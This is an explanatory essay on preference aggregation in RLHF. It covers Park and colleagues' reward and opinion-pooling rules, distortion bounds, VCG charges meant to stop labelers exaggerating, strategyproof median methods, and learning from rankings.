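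The lack of a fixed zero for rewards also leaves a gap in one of Park and colleagues' proofs, which is meant to bound, for every α, how much combined reward is lost by training on estimated rewards. The proof assumes that if the estimated differences in reward between responses are nearly right for each person, the differences in combined reward are nearly right too. Ana's shift is a counterexample, since it leaves each person's differences correct but can reverse the combined ranking. The constant meant to limit the error is infinite unless α = 0, so for other values the proof needs another assumption that fixes people's reward levels.

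One possible fix is to measure each person's rewards by how far they exceed that person's lowest reward. Park and colleagues mention that their rules could be extended in roughly this way, but they don't develop the idea. It would treat everyone's least favorite answer as equally bad, which seems wrong if one person finds theirs dull and another finds theirs degrading.

### Pooling opinions instead of rewards

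Park and colleagues also propose a way to train a single model without estimating rewards. Each labeler gives a probabilistic opinion, spreading 100% over the available answers instead of picking one. A labeler can then distinguish a 55–45 preference from a 95–5 one. The pooled probability of answer a is

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average of the opinions, at α = 0 it is their geometric mean, and at α = −∞ it is the lowest probability anyone gives the answer. During training, the algorithm draws an answer from the pooled distribution and treats it as the preferred one.

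Park and colleagues present a theorem that pooling opinions is equivalent to combining rewards with the same α, if opinions follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, the probability a person gives an answer is e raised to that person's reward for it, divided by the sum of that quantity over all answers. The proof assumes that this divisor is the same for everyone, but the theorem's stated condition, a common lower bound on rewards, doesn't ensure that.

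Ana's original rewards correspond to an opinion of 88–12 and Ben's to 38–62. Pooling with α = −∞ takes the lower number for each answer, 38 and 12, and rescales them to 76–24. Combining the rewards first gives rewards of 0.5 and 0, which Plackett-Luce converts to 62–38. After Ana's shift, the combined rewards favor the second answer, 38–62, while the pooled opinions stay at 76–24. The two methods always agree at α = 0, where the divisors cancel.

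Pooling opinions therefore removes the arbitrary constants, but it doesn't show who is worse off. A person who finds both answers intolerable gives the same 50–50 opinion as someone who is happy with either.

### How much average welfare is lost

Even a developer who wants to maximize the average can miss it, as in the 60/40 example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by "distortion", which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the model may deliver only half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with every utility gap multiplied by s, so a larger s means more decisive choices. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion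 below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. In the worst case, a small minority badly wants one answer and the majority slightly prefers all the others. The groups are sized so that every comparison splits 50–50, so the data don't identify the answer with the highest average.

Ordinary RLHF can do worse. Its distortion is at most the square of that figure, or 6.4 for s = 5, when there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It trains the model in a game, so that no rival under the same limit would win more than half of the comparisons against it.

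The lower bound depends on having little data from each user. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons would reveal a person's utilities up to a constant, which is enough to compare options by their average utility. Recording who made each choice, as Park and colleagues do, could therefore matter more than finding a better rule for anonymous data.

One model can also give different answers to different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, its method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Different answers would not help the town, which needs one text for everybody.

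### Choices that come before the formula

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers also have to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and about which options. Companies often recruit labelers through crowdwork platforms, but the people affected by a model could instead choose representatives, or developers could select a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do. The feedback could be comparisons, ratings or written comments. The options could be single responses, sets of responses, or probabilities of giving each response. On a controversial question, varying the response in this last way might be fairer than always giving the same answer.

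Park and colleagues answer some of these questions. They specify the form of feedback (comparisons or probabilistic opinions), give every labeler equal weight, and supply a family of formulas for combining preferences. They don't say who the labelers should be. If 900 of 1,000 labelers come from one country, the average will mostly reflect that country's preferences. One of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals addresses this by predicting ratings from people's characteristics, then combining the predictions for a simulated sample of everyone affected. Park and colleagues' formula could be used for that last step.

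Conitzer and colleagues also ask which voting axioms matter for AI. One candidate is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change whether a different option wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its votes may split 26–26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. This matters for chatbots because they often produce near-identical responses. The Borda count, which ordinary RLHF follows, badly violates the axiom. Park and colleagues' reward rules satisfy it if the individual rewards are accurate, because a response's combined reward doesn't depend on the other responses offered.

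Pooled training can satisfy some axioms too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry training objective can make a reward model respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. But following the majority is a contestable goal, since in the earlier 60/40 example it would mean selecting answer A even though B had the higher average reward.

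## What if people misreport their preferences to steer the model?

Any rule for combining preferences depends on what people report, and someone who knows the rule may get a better result by exaggerating. Park and colleagues give an example in which labelers state probabilistic opinions about two answers. One labeler slightly prefers the first answer, with the opinion (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else holds (0.2, 0.8). The developers pool the opinions with α = −∞, so only the lowest probability given to each answer counts. If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to that labeler's true opinion, (0.6, 0.4).

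One person could do the same however many other labelers there were, even a million, and could rule out the second answer altogether by reporting (1, 0). If the developers averaged the opinions of 1,000 labelers, the same person could raise the first answer's share by at most 0.04 percentage points. A rule that protects whoever is worst off has to respond strongly to a single report, which also makes it easy to abuse.

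### Charging labelers for their influence

Park and colleagues' remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists. The developers choose the pooled opinion p* with the smallest total distance from all the reports. They then charge each labeler for the loss that the labeler's report causes the others. Labeler i's charge is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p^*) \;-\; \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

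where Pⱼ is labeler j's report and d measures the distance between two opinions. The first sum is the others' total distance from the chosen opinion, and the second is what their total would have been if labeler i had stayed out. (Park and colleagues' printed formula has labeler i's own report inside both sums, but their general definition of the mechanism shows that they mean the others' reports.)

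A labeler with true opinion pᵢ wants the result to be close to pᵢ and the charge to be low. The labeler's total cost is

$$d(p_i, p^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p^*) \;-\; \text{a term that labeler } i \text{ cannot affect}$$

The first two terms add up to what the developers minimize when labeler i reports pᵢ. An honest report therefore leads them to the best result for labeler i, who cannot do better by lying, whatever the others report.

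Suppose three labelers hold opinions over two answers, one at (0.6, 0.4) and two at (0.2, 0.8). We measure the distance between opinions by the KL divergence, which is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a)/p(a)) over the answers and is zero when two opinions match. The pooled opinion is then the average of the reports. The table shows what happens to the first labeler if the other two are honest.

| First labeler's report | Pooled opinion | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total cost |
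|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| (1, 0), exaggerated | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |
| (0.2, 0.8), copying the others | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.382 | 0 | 0.382 |

Without the charge, exaggerating would pay, because it cuts the distance from 0.148 to 0.036. With the charge, honesty is cheapest.

Honest labelers still pay, and those with unusual opinions pay more. When all three are honest, each of the two labelers in the majority pays 0.019, less than a quarter of what the first labeler pays. The first labeler is still better off taking part, because staying out would leave the pooled opinion at (0.2, 0.8) and give that labeler a loss of 0.382. This holds only if the model will affect that labeler either way.

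Park and colleagues extend the mechanism to their other pooling rules by giving each α its own distance. Their theorem needs a small correction at α = 0, where they name the KL divergence. Used as above, the KL divergence gives the average, which is the α = 1 rule. Swapping the two opinions in the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the α = 0 rule. The distances are also undefined at α = −∞, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the rule in the opening example.

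### What the mechanism assumes

The guarantee depends on labelers valuing a unit of closeness to the result the same as a unit of money. Suppose the first labeler cares twice as much about the result. Reporting honestly then gives a total loss of 2 × 0.148 + 0.087 = 0.384, while reporting (0.8, 0.2) gives only 0.345. A rich labeler could be in this position simply because the charge matters less to them. The usual VCG mechanism avoids the problem by asking people how much money each outcome is worth to them. Park and colleagues' labelers report only probabilities, which don't show how much they care about the result.

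The choice of α raises a similar difficulty. A developer might lower α to protect the worst-off, but each α comes with its own distance, and honesty is labelers' best choice only if that distance describes how they feel about the result. Choosing α therefore involves an assumption about labelers' psychology as well as a decision about fairness.

The method also depends on labelers not colluding. If the two labelers in the majority agree to report (0, 1), the average moves to (0.2, 0.8), which is their shared opinion. This lowers each one's total cost from 0.063 to 0.056 and raises the honest first labeler's from 0.236 to 0.828. More than half of that 0.828 is the charge for disagreeing with opinions that nobody holds.

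Finally, someone needs the power to collect the charges. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems have no way to do this, but they consider it reasonable and possible, especially where everyone has to share one model. They suggest that a government agency regulating large models could collect the charges as taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could adjust its payments to labelers. The second option seems easier to arrange, because the company could deduct the charge from a fixed fee without changing anyone's incentives. A tax that is highest for people with unusual opinions would probably be much harder to defend, even if it made them report honestly. Park and colleagues' experiments don't test the mechanism, so they provide no evidence on whether real labelers would understand it or respond as the theory predicts.

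### Truthfulness without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if honest reporting is each labeler's best choice whatever the others do. The paper proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Pessimistic Social Welfare is strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare aims for the highest average reward while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, but a single dishonest labeler can destroy almost all of the achievable average reward. The possible loss has no fixed limit because it grows with the range of rewards the model allows.

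A person can steer the model by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about. Suppose nine people want a formal answer and a tenth wants a casual one. Nobody minds how long the answer is, but the casual one is shorter. If the tenth person pretends to care enormously about brevity, the casual answer can get the highest average reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. They show that such a method would amount to a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always follows the same voter or only chooses between two fixed options. Suppose a method always follows the first of ten labelers, who values answer B at 1 and answer A at 0.99. The other nine value A at 1 and B at 0. The method picks B, which has an average value of 0.1, even though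 A's average is 0.999. This is a worst case, and a strategyproof method may do much better when people mostly agree.

The result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' result, because Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude payments, which they regard as often impractical. Labelers in their setting care only about the reward they get from the trained model. The voting theorem also allows people to have any preferences, whereas Park and colleagues add payments and assume that everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own opinion.

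With only two answers, that second assumption is enough for a truthful rule without payments. The developers could use the median opinion instead of the average. In the three-labeler example, the reported probabilities for the first answer are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the median is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the first labeler reported 1. But the median doesn't reflect how far that labeler is from the others, and the total distance is 0.382, compared with 0.236 for the average. With payments, the developers can take account of the minority's opinion without giving labelers a reason to exaggerate.

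Kleine Buening and colleagues base their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), on the same idea. The algorithm first estimates how much weight each labeler gives each feature of a response, along with a range of plausible errors. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labelers. It then chooses the language model that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data.

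This makes lying nearly pointless if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. With accurate estimates, the majority's preferred direction then decides each feature, so nobody can change the tone by lying about brevity. Real responses often don't meet this condition, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a related case in ordinary RLHF. If labelers are perfectly consistent and can lie only about which response they prefer, the outcome approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue. If they can also misreport how strongly they prefer it, by changing how often they choose it, they can manipulate the result.

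The most that a labeler can gain by lying to the median algorithm shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover good responses, the loss in average reward is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

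The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as more people take part. That doesn't happen in the earlier 60/40 example, where the median favors A and the average favors B no matter how many people the developers ask. A rule that resists exaggeration has trouble responding to a minority whose strong preferences are sincere.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also doesn't require full strategyproofness, which it describes as typically too restrictive. Its method instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. If each group cares only about how often the language model gives that group's favorite answer, as the paper assumes, a group still does best by naming its favorite honestly.

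### Labelers who don't care about the result

Park et al. and Kleine Buening et al. worry about labelers who care enough about the model to misreport their preferences, but many paid labelers may not care about it. Under Park et al.'s mechanism, a labeler who doesn't care about the result would only want to keep the charge down. In the table, copying the others reduces the charge to zero. Such a labeler would therefore do best to guess the majority's opinion, perhaps without reading the answers.

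Checking whether labelers made an effort is difficult because preference data usually has no "true label", as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. An unusual choice may be careless or may reflect a real difference in taste. The quality of the trained model doesn't show which, because it depends on many labelers and becomes visible only much later.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers who decide both how hard to work and whether to report honestly what they find. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed answers, honest reporting and effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but so far they only hope to prove that it has all three.

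Another possibility is to reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for rules that give workers more influence over later rounds, or more pay, if they are honest than if they lie. This approach suits tasks that some workers do better than others. It is less clear who should gain influence when workers disagree because their values differ.

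### Learning from rankings alone

Park and colleagues' mechanism also needs exact probabilities, which many people would struggle to give. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) calculates VCG payments from pairwise comparisons instead. In its example, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. The operator estimates each household's costs from that household's comparisons, then works out the cheapest plan and the payments. A household can still gain by lying, but quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the most it can gain. The method assumes that the operator knows how consistently each household chooses, so comparing one person's preferences with another's remains a problem.

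Zhang also co-wrote *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on learning from rankings instead of numerical scores. It notes that people usually find it easier to rank options than to score them consistently, and may not want to reveal exactly how much they value an option. The paper studies a system that repeatedly offers options and sees only how a user ranks them. An example is a service that sends each request to one of several language models. Learning succeeds if the system's average shortfall, compared with always using the single best option, approaches zero.

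Rankings sometimes give too little information for this. If the rankings reflect only the latest round, and users rank fairly consistently, no algorithm can succeed against every possible sequence of preferences. The proof resembles the 60/40 example, but with moments in time instead of people. Two histories can produce the same rankings on average even though a different option is best in each.

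Learning becomes possible under the following conditions, provided that users are neither too consistent nor too random.

| What the ranking reflects | Options ranked each round | Limit on how much preferences may change |
|---|---|---|
| The latest round | All, or only those offered | Total change must grow more slowly than the number of rounds |
| The average so far | All | None |
| The average so far | Only those offered | Total change must grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of rounds |

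Some inconsistency helps because a user who always puts the better option first reveals nothing about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues measure consistency with a temperature τ, where lower values mean more predictable rankings. Their upper bound on the estimation error contains the factor τ(e^{1/τ} + 1)², which is about 14 at τ = 1 but about 49 million at τ = 0.1. When rankings reflect the average so far, learning can still fail if τ is close enough to zero.

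In a simulation with four language models and a reward model standing in for the user, the system's average shortfall shrank over time. Further simulations ran for 10 million rounds and estimated preferences from at least 50,000 recent rankings at a time, far more than a single person would provide.

The paper assumes that users' rankings are honest, so its algorithms offer no protection against a user who misreports. It also does not address conflicts of value. When users differ, it measures success by their total utility, without discussing whether that is the right way to weigh their interests. It also covers games between players with different interests, and shows that if all players use its algorithms, their average play approaches an equilibrium where none of them would gain by switching to a single fixed action. That equilibrium may still be unfair to some of them.
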